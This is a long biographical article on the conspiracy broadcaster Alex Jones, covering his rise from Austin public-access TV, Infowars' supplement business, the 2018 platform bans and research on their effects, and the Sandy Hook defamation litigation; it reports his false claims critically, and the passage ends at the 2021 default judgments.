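# Alex Jones: A Career from Austin Public-Access Television to Infowars and Its Liquidation

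## From Austin public-access television to Infowars and the films, 1993–2012

Alex Jones, born in 1974, is a Texas broadcaster and filmmaker and one of the best-known conspiracy theorists in the United States. He has worked from Austin since the 1990s, first on local cable television and radio, then through a nationally syndicated radio program and Infowars, the website and media brand he founded in 1999. Outside his own audience, he is best known for falsely claiming that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut was a hoax. Juries later awarded more than a billion dollars in damages against him over that claim. By 2012 he had been making similar claims about other killings for well over a decade.

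Nearly all of those claims rest on one theory, the New World Order. The Daily Dot's *Alex Jones* describes it as a plot by global elites to take over the world through terror attacks they arrange themselves. Jones calls these elites "globalists" and says they are building an authoritarian world government. The theory predates Jones, who as a teenager read *None Dare Call It Conspiracy*, a 1971 book in which Gary Allen argued that international bankers, rather than elected officials, ran American politics. Jones has called it the easiest introduction to the subject. Allen belonged to the circle of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group that saw conspiracy behind much of public life. Goldberg (2009), in *Truther Consequences*, placed Jones in the same tradition, which was isolationist, hostile to Wall Street and suspicious of elites in general.

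Jones says that an elite uses false flags to get a free people to accept a dictatorship. A false flag is an attack that one party stages so that another takes the blame. Governments have staged them, as in 1939, when German agents faked a Polish raid on a radio station at Gleiwitz and Hitler used it as a pretext for invading Poland. Jones extends the pattern to almost any large attack, reasoning that frightened people give up their rights and somebody must have wanted that. Finding a culprit can't disprove this reasoning, which is its flaw, because Jones can still call a convicted bomber a patsy.

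Early in 1993 federal agents besieged the Branch Davidians, an armed religious sect, for 51 days at their compound outside Waco, Texas. On April 19 the compound burned and some 80 people died. Jones, who was about to finish high school, concluded that the government had murdered them. His claim had some factual basis. In 1999 the FBI admitted, after six years of denials, that on the last morning its agents had fired tear-gas rounds capable of starting a fire. The next year a special counsel, John Danforth, found that those rounds had not caused the blaze and that the Davidians had set it themselves. On the second anniversary of the fire Timothy McVeigh, who wanted revenge for Waco, blew up the federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Jones blamed the government for the bombing too, but he had no comparable evidence for that claim.

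### Austin Access and KJFK

Public-access television was an unusually easy way into broadcasting. American cities that license cable companies can require them to set aside channels for residents, who make their own programs with shared equipment and without an editor's oversight. In Austin, a contractor ran these channels for the city, and Jones hosted a live call-in show on them. The usual date given for his start is 1993. The Austin Chronicle, the city's alternative weekly, put it at about 1995 in a 1998 profile, and Jones said in 2000 that he had been at the station for six years, which would mean about 1994.

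Jeff Davis, another host, told the paper that about 20 programmers were broadcasting in the same vein, against big government, big corporations and the United Nations. Davis, who was no longer on speaking terms with Jones, also said that Jones had learned from him, which Jones vehemently denied. Jones said that black helicopters had followed him home, but he did not share some other hosts' enthusiasm for flying saucers, saying he could prove that the Federal Reserve was private but could not prove UFOs. He called himself a classical liberal, regarded the two parties as a single racket, and denounced the racists in what he called the patriot movement.

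Many people watched Jones's show without believing him. Marcotte (2016), in *The dangerous rise of Alex Jones*, recalled gathering with college friends in the mid-to-late 1990s to make fun of it. The access station's spokesman said much the same of its viewers. This bothered Jones, who complained that people cheered him on and then did nothing.

Jones's relations with the other hosts were bad. In July 2000 The Austin Chronicle reported complaints from current and former programmers that he used station rules and legal threats to push critics off the air. Jones answered that they had harassed, threatened and assaulted him. The paper found no hard evidence that he was behind the suspension that started the dispute, and the station's director said that neither of the two complaints in that case came from him. Jones admitted filing two or three complaints over the years.

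In 1996 KJFK, a commercial FM station in Austin, gave Jones a talk program. His father, a dentist, had arranged the meeting with the station manager, according to Raw Story's *‘QVC for conspiracy’* (2017), which summarized a BuzzFeed profile, and Jones did well at the audition. He called the show *The Final Edition*, a joke that the government might shut him down on any given night, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Media Clips* column. By the summer of 1998 he had moved from a short weekend slot to an hour every weeknight and four hours on Saturdays. The station's operations director praised him for creating a "good buzz" and insisted that it was not an act.

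KJFK fired Jones around the start of December 1999. Nichols (1999), in *Media Clips*, reported both sides' accounts. The operations manager told the local daily that Jones's views made the program hard to sell to advertisers. The manager said the station had not censored Jones, only asked him to broaden his subjects. Jones called the firing "purely political". He said his bosses had told him eleven weeks earlier to stop criticizing President Clinton, other politicians and the Marines, and to drop his campaign to rebuild the Branch Davidians' church. An executive of the company that owned KJFK had suggested he talk about sex and relationships instead, which Jones said he took as a joke.

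Jones was not fired for low ratings. His claim to be first in every demographic was exaggerated, but the figures Nichols checked showed him beating KLBJ-AM, the only real competition in talk radio, in his time slot. *Chronicle* readers had also voted for him that year in the paper's poll of local radio hosts. But a program can have many listeners and few willing sponsors, so the two accounts are more compatible than either side allowed. Both sides agree that management wanted him to talk about something else, but they disagree about why. Nichols had no sales figures to settle the question, and KJFK did not return his calls. Jones looked into suing for wrongful termination and had a rival access host questioned under oath about any part in the firing, but the suit never went ahead.

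### Genesis, Infowars and September 11

Jones was already broadcasting online when KJFK fired him. The Infowars website had been up since March 1999, and Nichols's report shows that by the time of the firing he was also doing a second program from his house, which went out over the web and on "about 35" AM, FM and shortwave stations. ABC News' *Who is Alex Jones?*, which reports that the Infowars domain name cost him $9, follows the usual account in which he started over on the internet after losing his job, but that order is slightly wrong. The firing did take him off Austin's commercial airwaves. Some years later he was back on them at another local station, KWNX, according to The Austin Chronicle.

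Jones reached the 35 stations through a syndicator, the Genesis Communications Network in Minnesota. A syndicator distributes one program to many independent stations, which fill their schedules cheaply, and earns money by selling some of the advertising time. Genesis's owner, Ted Anderson, also ran Midas Resources, a gold-coin and precious-metals firm that sponsored the show. In The Texas Tribune's *How Alex Jones, conspiracy theorist extraordinaire* (2016), Anderson remembered the young Jones as having drive and "not a terribly big audience".

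This arrangement had a great advantage for Jones over KJFK, because ordinary sponsors might avoid a host who expected martial law, but a man selling gold had good reason to want him. Listeners who distrust the government are apt to distrust its money. The New York Times' *Ties Between Alex Jones and Radio Network Show Economics of Misinformation* (2022) traced a business model of niche advertisers, fund drives, subscriptions and survival goods to the partnership, and found that many others had copied it. Infowars began as a smaller part of the same economy, a mail-order outlet for Jones's videos. Listeners learned from the radio show where to order them.

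By 2001 more than 100 stations carried the program. On July 25 of that year, according to Slate's *Where Did 9/11 Conspiracies Come From?* (2011), Jones spent two and a half hours on Austin access television recounting what he considered the history of false flags. He started with the Gulf of Tonkin incident, which President Johnson used to take the country deeper into Vietnam, and went on to the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the Oklahoma City bombing. He showed the phone numbers of Congress and the White House on screen and urged viewers to call and say they knew the government was planning terrorism. He said Osama bin Laden was the "boogeyman" the system needed.

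Six weeks later hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Jones opened that day's program by saying he had been right, and put the odds at "98 percent" that the government had orchestrated a "controlled bombing". Within a month more than 70 stations had dropped him.

Jones has used his claim to have predicted the attacks ever since, but it is weaker than it sounds. In 2006 he told CNN that he had had "intel" two months ahead and had named bin Laden as the patsy for an attack on the towers. He had named bin Laden, but the FBI had already put bin Laden on its most-wanted list in 1999, after the bombing of two American embassies in Africa. In Slate's account of the July broadcast, the World Trade Center appears in a list of past attacks, as the target of the 1993 bombing. Jones also forecast an attack by the American government, whereas al-Qaeda planned and carried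 out the hijackings. Federal engineers who studied the collapses for years concluded that the aircraft impacts and the fires had brought down the towers, and they found no evidence of explosives.

The military's first timeline of the September 11 attacks was wrong, which helped the doubters. It implied that fighter jets had been sent up in time to intercept the plane that hit the Pentagon, raising the question of why they failed. The 9/11 Commission used subpoenas to establish that the military had learned of the hijackings much too late, but Slate points out that the theory had already spread by then. Corrections had little effect on Jones. WNYC Studios' *The Plane Truth in Theory* records that when the magazine *Popular Mechanics* rejected the main September 11 theories, he complained on public radio that it had built "a straw man".

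Jones slowly regained the stations he had lost. The Iraq war soured many people on the Bush administration, which gave some seniority to Jones, who had accused it from the first day. "I am the progenitor of the entire enchilada," he told Slate. In 2006 the actor Charlie Sheen said on the show that the government might be hiding the truth about the attacks, and cable news began to book Jones as a guest. He was on more than 60 stations by 2011 and 129 by 2016.

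The size of Jones's audience is uncertain. Slate put it at three million a day for 2011, while another count for 2010 was around two million a week. The figure of five million a day quoted in 2016 came from Jones himself, and The Texas Tribune warned that nobody could easily confirm it.

### The films

Jones made one or two films in most of these years, and he usually directed and narrated them himself. These are the main ones up to 2012.

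| Film | Year | What Jones claims in it |
|---|---|---|
| *America: Destroyed by Design* | 1998 | The United States is surrendering its sovereignty to a world government |
| *Dark Secrets: Inside Bohemian Grove* | 2000 | Powerful men attend an occult ritual at a private camp in California |
| *9/11: The Road to Tyranny* | 2002 | The government arranged the September 11 attacks to bring in a police state |
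| *TerrorStorm* | 2006 | Governments have long staged terrorism against their own people |
| *Endgame* | 2007 | A world government will kill 80 percent of humanity and enslave the rest |
| *The Obama Deception* | 2009 | Barack Obama is a front man for the bankers behind the New World Order |
| *Police State 4: The Rise of FEMA* | 2010 | The federal disaster-relief agency is preparing martial law and internment camps |

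Jones's early films were rough. The Austin Chronicle's review *The Best of Alex Jones* (2000) describes a compilation tape in which Jones shouts at politicians and gets arrested for refusing to give a thumbprint at a state licensing office. The reviewer thought it was a tape for sympathizers to pass around, and wondered whether a "real" documentary might follow in about ten years.

In 2000 Jones and an assistant, Mike Hanson, got into the Bohemian Grove and filmed the opening weekend's ceremony, according to Wikipedia's *Alex Jones (radio)*. The Grove is a redwood camp where a San Francisco men's club entertains politicians and executives every summer. At the ceremony, members burn an effigy representing their worldly cares in front of a giant stone owl. In his film, Jones presented this as pagan worship with a mock human sacrifice, while the club regards it as an old piece of amateur theatre.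 The footage is real, and the event is odd enough that both interpretations have found believers. But the ceremony is not evidence of what the guests do in office, which is what Jones needed to show.

*Endgame: Blueprint for Global Enslavement* is Jones's fullest statement of the theory. The 139-minute film came out on November 1, 2007. *How Alex Jones Helped Enrich the Global Elites He Railed Against* (Independent Media Institute, 2022) quotes its promise of a "secret plan for humanity's extermination".

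According to a summary that a blogger posted that December, titled *Endgame* (2007), Jones first argues that banking cartels have paid for both sides of almost every war since 1800, and that the Rothschild family took over the British economy and then financed all parties to the First World War. In his account, the war served the elites by creating a demand for world government, in the form of the League of Nations, and when the League failed they turned to quieter methods. Southern's synopsis for the film guide AllMovie, *Endgame*, lists the next subjects as the founding of the Bilderberg Group, a North American transport "control grid" and the collapse of the United States. Bilderberg is a private yearly conference of politicians, executives and academics, which Jones treats as the elites' planning committee. He claims that nations are to merge into regional unions, and then into one state.

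Jones argues that the people planning a world government are eugenicists who believe that most human beings are unfit to live, and that they will use its power to kill four-fifths of the population. The film database RMDB's *Endgame* entry describes a last stage of the plan in which advanced technology lets the "elites" live forever. Jones told his radio audience a version of the same story, in which the United Nations would release plagues, the survivors would live as slaves in crowded cities, and the elite would have fewer rivals for "life extension technologies".

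In Jones's account, the survivors are kept under surveillance through technology. In another Jones film, built around an interview with the producer Aaron Russo, the control grid tracks everyone through implanted microchips. According to View and Review, another film database, Russo claimed, with no evidence but his own word, that a member of the Rockefeller family had told him of the plan before September 11.

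Several steps in the argument of *Endgame* can be checked. The League of Nations did come into being in 1920, and the US Senate blocked only American membership. Eugenics was also real and had rich and respectable supporters in the early twentieth century. From this history, Jones goes on to allege a present-day plan for mass murder, for which he has no document or inside witness.

The best test of the film's claims is the North American Union, a merger of the United States, Canada and Mexico, because Jones predicted it for the near future and gave it a good deal of the film. The prediction had some basis. In 2005 the three governments had begun talks on common regulations and border security, and Texas was planning a huge corridor of toll roads and railways. But the prediction failed. The talks ended in 2009 without a union, and Texas gave up the corridor after local opposition. In 2020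 the three countries replaced their old trade agreement with a new one and kept their separate borders, currencies and legislatures. A post also called *Endgame* (2009), on a conspiracist blog, recommended the film and admitted that the union had not come about, but passed on the explanation that Bilderberg had put the idea on hold. If the plan can always be on hold, no missed date can count against the theory. The extermination has not begun either, and the world's population has grown from about 6.7 billion when the film came out to more than eight billion now.

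Jones's claims about internment camps have a similar history. By 2000 he was telling Austin viewers that the authorities would soon be taking citizens to camps and had already started in some places. Ten years later, in *Police State 4*, he was still predicting the camps.

*Endgame* also raises the question of antisemitism, because antisemites have told the story of the Rothschilds buying both sides of a war since the nineteenth century. Some critics hear "globalists" as a code word for Jews. Jones rejects this. He said in one broadcast that people accuse him of it whenever he talks about world government, and in the same broadcast he called Rahm Emanuel, the former White House chief of staff, and his two brothers the "Jewish mafia". Nichols wrote in 1999 that Jones, unlike much of the black-helicopter crowd, was not racist and saved his anger for governments and corporations, but that view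 became harder to maintain later.

Jones's films reached more people as they became cheaper to watch. At first people bought tapes by mail or found them in Austin, where, according to Westword, Jones looked after a shelf of conspiracy documentaries at a popular video store and showed his work at a local cinema in 2007. The director Richard Linklater cast him in small parts in *Waking Life* and *A Scanner Darkly*, more or less as himself. By 2004 the films had a subscription website. A commercial distributor released *Endgame* on DVD, and Netflix's listing classifies it as a documentary and includes "cerebral" among its descriptions. Jones's films were then posted in full on YouTube for free, which is how *The Obama Deception* reached its audience. Free films earn little directly, but they brought people to Jones's show, which sold products.

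By then radio was only one of Jones's outlets. Texas Monthly's *Alex Jones Is About to Explode* (2010) described a program that went out live on the air and on web television at the same time. A year later *New York* magazine, as quoted in Reason's *Profiled*, reported that Jones had a staff of 25 and a newly built television studio, and was talking about starting a social network and a newspaper. He also complained that Glenn Beck, then a star at Fox News, had stolen his act. Adweek quoted him as saying that Beck had "climbed over my back". Jones was still selling videos, which dietary supplements would overtake later in the decade.

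## The Infowars business and its removal from major platforms in 2018

After 2013 Jones ran Infowars mainly as a retail business. Listeners paid nothing for his show, radio stations paid him no syndication fees, and YouTube and Facebook carried his videos for free. Between segments he sent people to the Infowars store, where Free Speech Systems (FSS), the Texas company he owned, sold supplements and survival goods. Brown (2017), in *Alex Jones's Infowars Media Empire Is Built to Sell Snake-Oil Diet Supplements*, ruled out advertising and subscriptions as the explanation for his income.

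Infowars sold some outside advertising. A body armor maker spent about $5,000 a month on ads, according to *Conspiracy theories made Alex Jones very rich. They may bring him down*, a September 2018 New York Times profile reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. But Jones's father, who helped run the business, guessed in a deposition that the store brought in "something like 80 percent" of Free Speech Systems' revenue, WKBW reported in *New court documents in defamation suit provide insights into the inner working*. When asked for a written business plan, he said it was in his son's head.

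Infowars sold another company's buckets of emergency food with its own sticker on them. On the morning of January 28, 2020, Jones promised one of his hosts talking points for a "Key food plug". That afternoon he told his audience that storable food was selling out everywhere but that his supplier could still deliver within nine days. The next morning Tim Fruge, his business manager, texted him that the day's takings were $405,000, including $245,000 for food. Fruge had earlier put the profit on $110,000 of food at almost $70,000.

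The messages come from Jones's phone and became public through the Sandy Hook litigation. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *‘Absolutely Bonkers’* (2023) is the fullest account of them. The center tracks the far right and has long opposed Jones, but the figures come from his manager. Some of the markups were very large. Infowars paid $4 for VasoBeet, a beet-juice supplement, and listed it at $39.95, about 900 percent more, with a sale price of $19.95.

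Jones testified in 2014 that the Infowars business was taking in more than $20 million a year. From September 2015 to the end of 2018, the store alone sold $165 million worth of goods. That comes to about $50 million a year, or $137,000 a day, before paying for the goods and a staff of about 75. HuffPost found the sales total in spreadsheets among the court filings, and The Independent reported it in *Alex Jones pleaded for financial support as Infowars store made $165m*.

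Infowars' audience was also growing. Its website had about 10 million visits in November 2016, more than *The Economist* or *Newsweek*. KRDO, a Colorado television station, cited Infowars' own data showing 40 million page views a month, but one visit can include several page views.

The evidence suggests that alarming stories sold products directly, though this is harder to prove. On September 24, 2014, Infowars published an article falsely claiming that no one had died at Sandy Hook, and visits to the site nearly doubled that day. Jones discussed the article on air the next day, and store revenue rose from $48,000 to more than $230,000, according to internal documents described in the Concord Monitor's *Infowars sales spiked as Jones talked about Sandy Hook* (2022). A discount could produce one such jump, but HuffPost found that the store's most profitable days followed segments on Sandy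 Hook.

SBS's *'Customers buy in, then they buy'* quotes Jones as saying of his products, "That's how we fund this revolution against the new world order." He may well believe this, but the business gave him a financial reason not to change his mind. He sold fluoride-free toothpaste to people he had told that fluoridated water stunts children's brains, and he would have lost customers by withdrawing the claim.

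### The products and the footage

In August 2017 Labdoor, a California company that tests supplements, reported on six Infowars products. It found no prohibited or harmful substances. Survival Shield was simply iodine, and Oxy-Powder was a compound of magnesium oxide and citric acid, both common in supplements. Labdoor judged that certain products contained too little of their ingredients to work as advertised. The same year an advocacy group, the Center for Environmental Health, reported potentially dangerous levels of lead in two Infowars products.

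On March 12, 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, New York's attorney general ordered Jones to stop claiming that his products, including a toothpaste called Superblue, worked against the virus. Jones texted Fruge the next morning that they should stop selling the toothpaste and not talk about it. They kept selling it for nearly a month, and the Southern Poverty Law Center counted more than 12,000 tubes in Fruge's reports. The Food and Drug Administration also sent a warning in April. Infowars added a disclaimer that its products were not meant to treat the coronavirus.

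Josh Owens, who was a video editor and field producer at Infowars from 2013 to 2017, according to his publisher's page, Hachette Book Group's *Josh Owens*, has described how it made some of its reports. In 2019 he wrote in The New York Times Magazine about a trip to Islamberg, a Muslim community in upstate New York that was falsely rumored to be a terrorist training camp. The crew did not find what Jones wanted, he wrote, so they made it up. In 2026 Owens described footage that he said Infowars had staged, a practice Jones accuses governments of on a larger scale. Owens now campaigns against conspiracy theories, and his word is not proof, but he was there and some of what he admits reflects badly on him.

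### Donald Trump

Jones had spent twenty years calling the Republican and Democratic parties a single racket. In December 2015 Donald Trump, then one of many Republican presidential candidates, gave him a half-hour live interview. Trump told Jones, "Your reputation is amazing," and promised, "I will not let you down." He also refused to apologize for saying that large numbers of Muslims in New Jersey had cheered the September 11 attacks. The Texas Tribune noted that fact-checkers had repeatedly refuted the claim.

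Jones could help Trump reach voters who distrusted ordinary politicians, and Trump appealed to Jones as a president who seemed to share his enemies. A Harvard study found that Infowars was the 13th most shared source among Trump's supporters on Twitter during the campaign. After the election, Infowars obtained a day pass to the White House, and Roger Stone, a former Trump adviser, hosted a show on the network. Jones objected when Trump ordered missile strikes on Syria in 2017 but remained an ally.

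Jones supported Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. The House committee that investigated the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol wrote to Jones that he had helped organize the rally just before the attack and had claimed a part in raising 80 percent of the rally's funding. It also cited his statement that the White House had told him to lead a march to the Capitol. Jones said he had tried to calm the crowd. When the committee questioned him, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself. Prosecutors did not charge him.

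Jones's alliance with Trump ended in 2026, at least for the time being, when Jones turned against him over the war with Iran. He said the war contradicted "America First", Trump's campaign slogan. He had made the same objection over Syria, and it fits the isolationism he took from the older conspiracist right.

### The removals

Deplatforming is the removal of a person or outlet from online services by the companies that run them. Jones's deplatforming took about seven months and began with strikes, the formal warnings YouTube issues before it closes a channel.

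| Date in 2018 | Company | Action | Rule the company cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | YouTube | A strike and the removal of a video that called David Hogg, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, a crisis actor (someone hired to play a victim) | Harassment and bullying |
| July 24 | YouTube | Another strike, the removal of four videos and a suspension of live streaming | Child endangerment and hate speech |
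| July 27 | Facebook | A 30-day suspension of Jones's profile and the removal of the same videos | Hate speech and bullying |
| August 5–6 | Apple | Removal of podcasts | Hate speech |
| August 6 | Facebook | Removal of four pages | Glorifying violence, and dehumanizing language about transgender people, Muslims and immigrants |
| August 6 | YouTube | Removal of Jones's main channel and others linked to it | Repeated violations and evasion of the July suspension |
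| August 6 | Spotify | Removal of podcasts | Hate content |
| September 6 | Twitter | Permanent ban on Jones and Infowars | Abusive behavior |
| September 7 | Apple | Removal of the Infowars app from the App Store | Defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content |
| September 20 | PayPal | Ten days' notice that it would stop processing payments | Promotion of hate and discrimination |

The last column does not include falsehood. Facebook said explicitly that false news played no part in its August 6 decision. The companies were under pressure over Jones's lies about Sandy Hook, which were already the subject of lawsuits, but they acted under their rules on hatred and harassment. Applying those rules was easier than judging what was true.

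Twitter let Jones stay for another month, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said at first that Jones had not broken its rules. On September 5 Jones went to Capitol Hill, where Dorsey was testifying, and berated the CNN reporter Oliver Darcy on video. Twitter banned him the next day, citing that video and earlier violations.

Jones called the removals "communist style censorship". He said a leftist and globalist cabal wanted to silence him before the midterm elections, and he falsely claimed that the Chinese government controlled Facebook and YouTube. The Infowars store held a sale with a "FIGHT THE BULLIES" banner. Jones also appealed to Trump on air, and eleven days later the president tweeted that social media companies were "totally discriminating" against conservatives.

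The complaint of censorship fails under American law because the First Amendment restrains the government and leaves private companies free to choose what they publish. But people outside Jones's circle also worried about private power. Senator Ted Cruz, whose father Jones had falsely linked to the murder of President Kennedy, asked "who the hell made Facebook the arbiter of political speech?" David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, warned that the same opaque rules often silenced people with far less power than Jones.

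There is no good evidence that the companies agreed on the removals in advance, and Twitter's delay is evidence against it. They did not need to agree, because once Apple had acted, on a Sunday evening, each of the others could follow at little risk and would have had to explain itself if it did not. Whether or not anyone planned it, a speaker who loses Apple, Facebook and YouTube within a day has no equivalent place to go and no common body to appeal to. This is a reason to object to the removals even if each decision was right under the company's own rules.

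### What the bans did

Three days after the August removals, Jones said, "The more I'm persecuted, the stronger I get." Jack Nicas of The New York Times tested this claim in an analysis that Pulse Uganda reprinted as *Alex Jones said bans would strengthen him; he was wrong*. He compared the three weeks before August 6 with the three weeks after and found that combined daily visits to the Infowars website and video views on its main YouTube and Facebook pages fell from nearly 1.4 million to about 715,000.

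This finding is less significant than it looks, because about 900,000 of the 1.4 million daily visits and views were views of videos on pages that no longer existed, which were bound to fall to zero. Visits to the website rose from roughly half a million a day to 715,000. TheWrap's *Alex Jones Sees Traffic Plummet After Facebook, YouTube Ban* wrongly reported that the website had lost half its visitors. MediaPost's *Alex Jones Wins Info War* reported that the site's traffic rose by a third in August, which contradicts the headline but is consistent with the data. Visits and views aren't directly comparable, but the site gained roughly one visit for every four video views lost.

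By early September, site visits and downloads of the Infowars app had both fallen back almost to their old levels. On the video sites that still accepted Jones, such as BitChute, his clips drew hundreds of views, compared with an average of 44,500 on YouTube. The analysis suggests that Jones had lost the people who used to come across him by accident, but it covered only three weeks and left out the app, Twitter and reposts by fans.

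Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, took a longer view. They collected tweets about Jones and two other banned figures for six months before and after each ban, nearly 1.2 million of them in Jones's case. They then fitted a regression to the daily counts:

log(expected tweets on day t) = c + αt + βi

Here α captures any gradual trend, and i switches from 0 to 1 at the ban, so β measures the sudden change. For Jones, β was −2.06. Since e^−2.06 is about 0.13, tweets about him fell by 87 percent, and the number of people posting about him fell by 85 percent.

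To check whether activity had fallen across Twitter, the researchers used the Drudge Report, a conservative news site with a comparable following, as a control. Relative to this control, the fall was 64 percent, which is the better figure to quote. Part of even that fall occurred because users can't reply to a removed account, and tweets naming Jones's handle fell from 520 a day to three. The data also include tweets by his opponents, who stopped demanding a ban once he was banned, and the months before the ban include the uproar of August.

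Banning Jones made people talk about him much less, but it had a weaker effect on his supporters. Jhaver and colleagues identified 2,935 supporters and found that their tweeting fell by a median of 9 percent. Of these, 1,234 posted significantly less and 934 significantly more. Their median score for severe toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.162 to 0.159, a statistically significant change but too small to matter in practice. Tweets containing "sandy hook" fell by 16 percent, but mentions of Bilderberg rose slightly.

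*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 people, including Jones. Data from one platform cannot show whether attention moved elsewhere after a ban, so the study used Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which do not depend on where a person posts. It compared people already banned with others whose bans came later. After twelve months, the bans had reduced attention by an estimated 63 percent on Google (95 percent confidence interval, 46 to 75) and 43 percent on Wikipedia (24 to 57). The reduction was larger for people who had been getting a lot of attention and for those banned over misinformation or manipulation. Temporary and permanent bans had similar effects.

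The comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the bans. They did so in the months before, but nobody can check whether they would have continued to. A scandal usually precedes a ban and draws attention of its own, so the researchers regard their estimate as a minimum. The figures are also averages, and none is an estimate for Jones.

None of these studies measured revenue, where Jones's prediction was more accurate. The store's sales averaged $137,000 a day in the years up to 2018. On a Tuesday in August 2019, a year after the bans, they were also $137,000. In the week ending July 29, 2022, when the first Sandy Hook trial opened, they were $962,000, or about $137,000 a day, according to bankruptcy filings reported by The Independent. The exact match is a coincidence, but the figures show no sign that sales collapsed. Between those dates, sales exceeded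 $700,000 on some days during the pandemic, and an economist hired by the Sandy Hook parents testified that FSS had sold $64 million worth of goods in 2021, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. That is more than in an average year before the bans.

Nobody knows what the store would have earned if it had kept access to YouTube and Facebook. Jones evidently felt the loss of the platforms. In 2019 and 2020 he texted people "please tweet" or a similar request at least 268 times. He told Paul Joseph Watson, a colleague who still had a large Twitter following, that Infowars was struggling to survive and that he might have to lay people off. He wanted Watson to send him people from outside his audience whom he could turn into regular listeners.

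Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that bans mostly cut off people who come across a speaker by chance and have less effect on those who seek the speaker out, which would reconcile the two sets of results. Jones's customers sought him out. A business like his can lose most of its casual audience and still maintain its sales for years, particularly during a pandemic, but it finds it harder to replace customers who leave.

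Not all of the bans lasted. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, later renaming it X, and at first refused to let Jones back, saying he had no mercy for anyone who used the deaths of children for gain. In December 2023, Musk polled users on whether to restore the account, and did so after they voted heavily in favor. In September 2025, YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that it would offer a way back to some creators whose channels it had closed under old rules on COVID-19 and elections. Jones opened a new channel within days, but YouTube removed it almost immediately, saying the program had not started yet.

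## The Sandy Hook defamation cases

On December 14, 2012, Adam Lanza shot his way into Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. He killed twenty first-grade children and six staff members, wounded two other people and then shot himself. Jones falsely told his audience for years that the shooting was a hoax. He has since admitted under oath that it happened.

### What Jones said

Jones suspected a false flag from the day of the shooting and told listeners its purpose was to take people's guns. At first he was cautious about the details. On January 27, 2013, he said he had not yet called the shooting "a staged event" but that the evidence pointed "more and more in that direction". In the same broadcast he questioned the grief of Robbie Parker, whose daughter Emilie had died, because Parker had smiled before speaking to the press. He also said he believed children had really been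 killed.

On December 28, 2014, Jones said of the Sandy Hook shooting that he had needed about a year to accept "that the whole thing was fake", and that after deep research he had found "it just pretty much didn't happen". Two weeks later he called the shooting "completely fake with actors".

A "crisis actor" was originally a performer who played a casualty in an emergency drill. People who believed the shooting was a hoax applied the term to the parents and said that the children were alive or had never existed. This turned a theory about the government into an accusation that particular families were faking their grief on television.

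Jones's lawyers deny that he made that accusation. In their 2025 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Broocks, Daughtry and Jordan told the US Supreme Court that by "hoax" and "staged" he meant the way politicians and the media had exploited real murders. This is a fair reading of some of the January 2013 broadcast. They also argue that when Jones spoke in December 2014 of people who "used the crisis", he accepted that there had been one. But he was describing what he used to think, and his next sentence began with "But then". They also quote him saying a day earlier that "they may have killed real kids". Jones often contradicted himself, and his milder statements do not show that he never made the accusation.

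In June 2017 Megyn Kelly of NBC interviewed Jones and Neil Heslin, whose six-year-old son Jesse had died. Heslin said he had held his son "with a bullet hole through his head". Eight days after the interview aired, the Infowars host Owen Shroyer said this was impossible, because the medical examiner had shown families photographs and kept them away from the bodies. Jones's lawyers still call Shroyer's comments accurate. But in their own petition they quote the examiner as saying that he did the children's autopsies first so that funeral directors could have the bodies. A father could hold his son at that point. Jones conceded that July that the parents had perhaps seen their children later.

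Jones took several more years to back away from his claims. In a 2019 deposition he blamed "a form of psychosis" for his belief that everything was staged. In August 2022 he told a Texas jury that the shooting was "100% real".

### The harassment

Relatives at both trials described death and rape threats, social media abuse and strangers who confronted them in person, as Vertuno (2026) reported in *Court slashes $50M judgment against Alex Jones*. Heslin testified that someone had shot at his house and car. Mark Barden said that conspiracy theorists had urinated on the grave of his son Daniel and threatened to dig up the coffin. William Aldenberg, an FBI agent who had gone into the school, learned that people online had decided he and David Wheeler, a bereaved father, were the same actor.

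Jones argued that nothing linked him to the harassment. His lawyers said nobody had proved that the harassers were even his listeners, and they argued that telling an audience to investigate for itself is protected speech. They relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court limited the liability of civil rights activists for other people's violence.

This argument has some force, since other people also spread the hoax theory and many of the harassers were anonymous. But there is evidence of a connection between Infowars and the harassment. In 2017 a court imprisoned a Florida woman, Lucy Richards, for threatening Leonard Pozner, whose son Noah died at Sandy Hook, and barred her from visiting a list of conspiracy websites that included Infowars. The families were also suing over the lie itself, which would have damaged their reputations even if no one had harassed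 them.

### The lawsuits and the defaults

Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. A plaintiff normally has to prove that the statement was false, that it was about them and that the defendant was at fault. The degree of fault required depends on who is suing. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Private people usually have to show only carelessness.

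Heslin and the parents of Noah Pozner sued Jones in Austin in April 2018. Scarlett Lewis, Jesse's mother, later joined Heslin's case. In May a group of families sued in Connecticut, alleging defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress and other wrongs.

Jones had named hardly any of the Connecticut plaintiffs, and his lawyers say that calling an event a hoax is an opinion about the event and accuses no one in particular. This defense is weak, because only 26 families had lost someone at the school, and anyone who says the children did not die is calling their parents liars. His lawyers also say the plaintiffs were public figures, since several had campaigned for gun control and one had spoken at the 2016 Democratic convention. This argument is stronger, although many of the plaintiffs became known only because of the murders.

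No jury considered these defenses, because judges in both states entered default judgments against Jones in 2021. In a default judgment, the court rules a defendant liable without a trial on liability because the defendant failed to meet court obligations. The court treats the defendant as having admitted the essential facts in the complaint, so the plaintiffs have to prove only how much they should receive.

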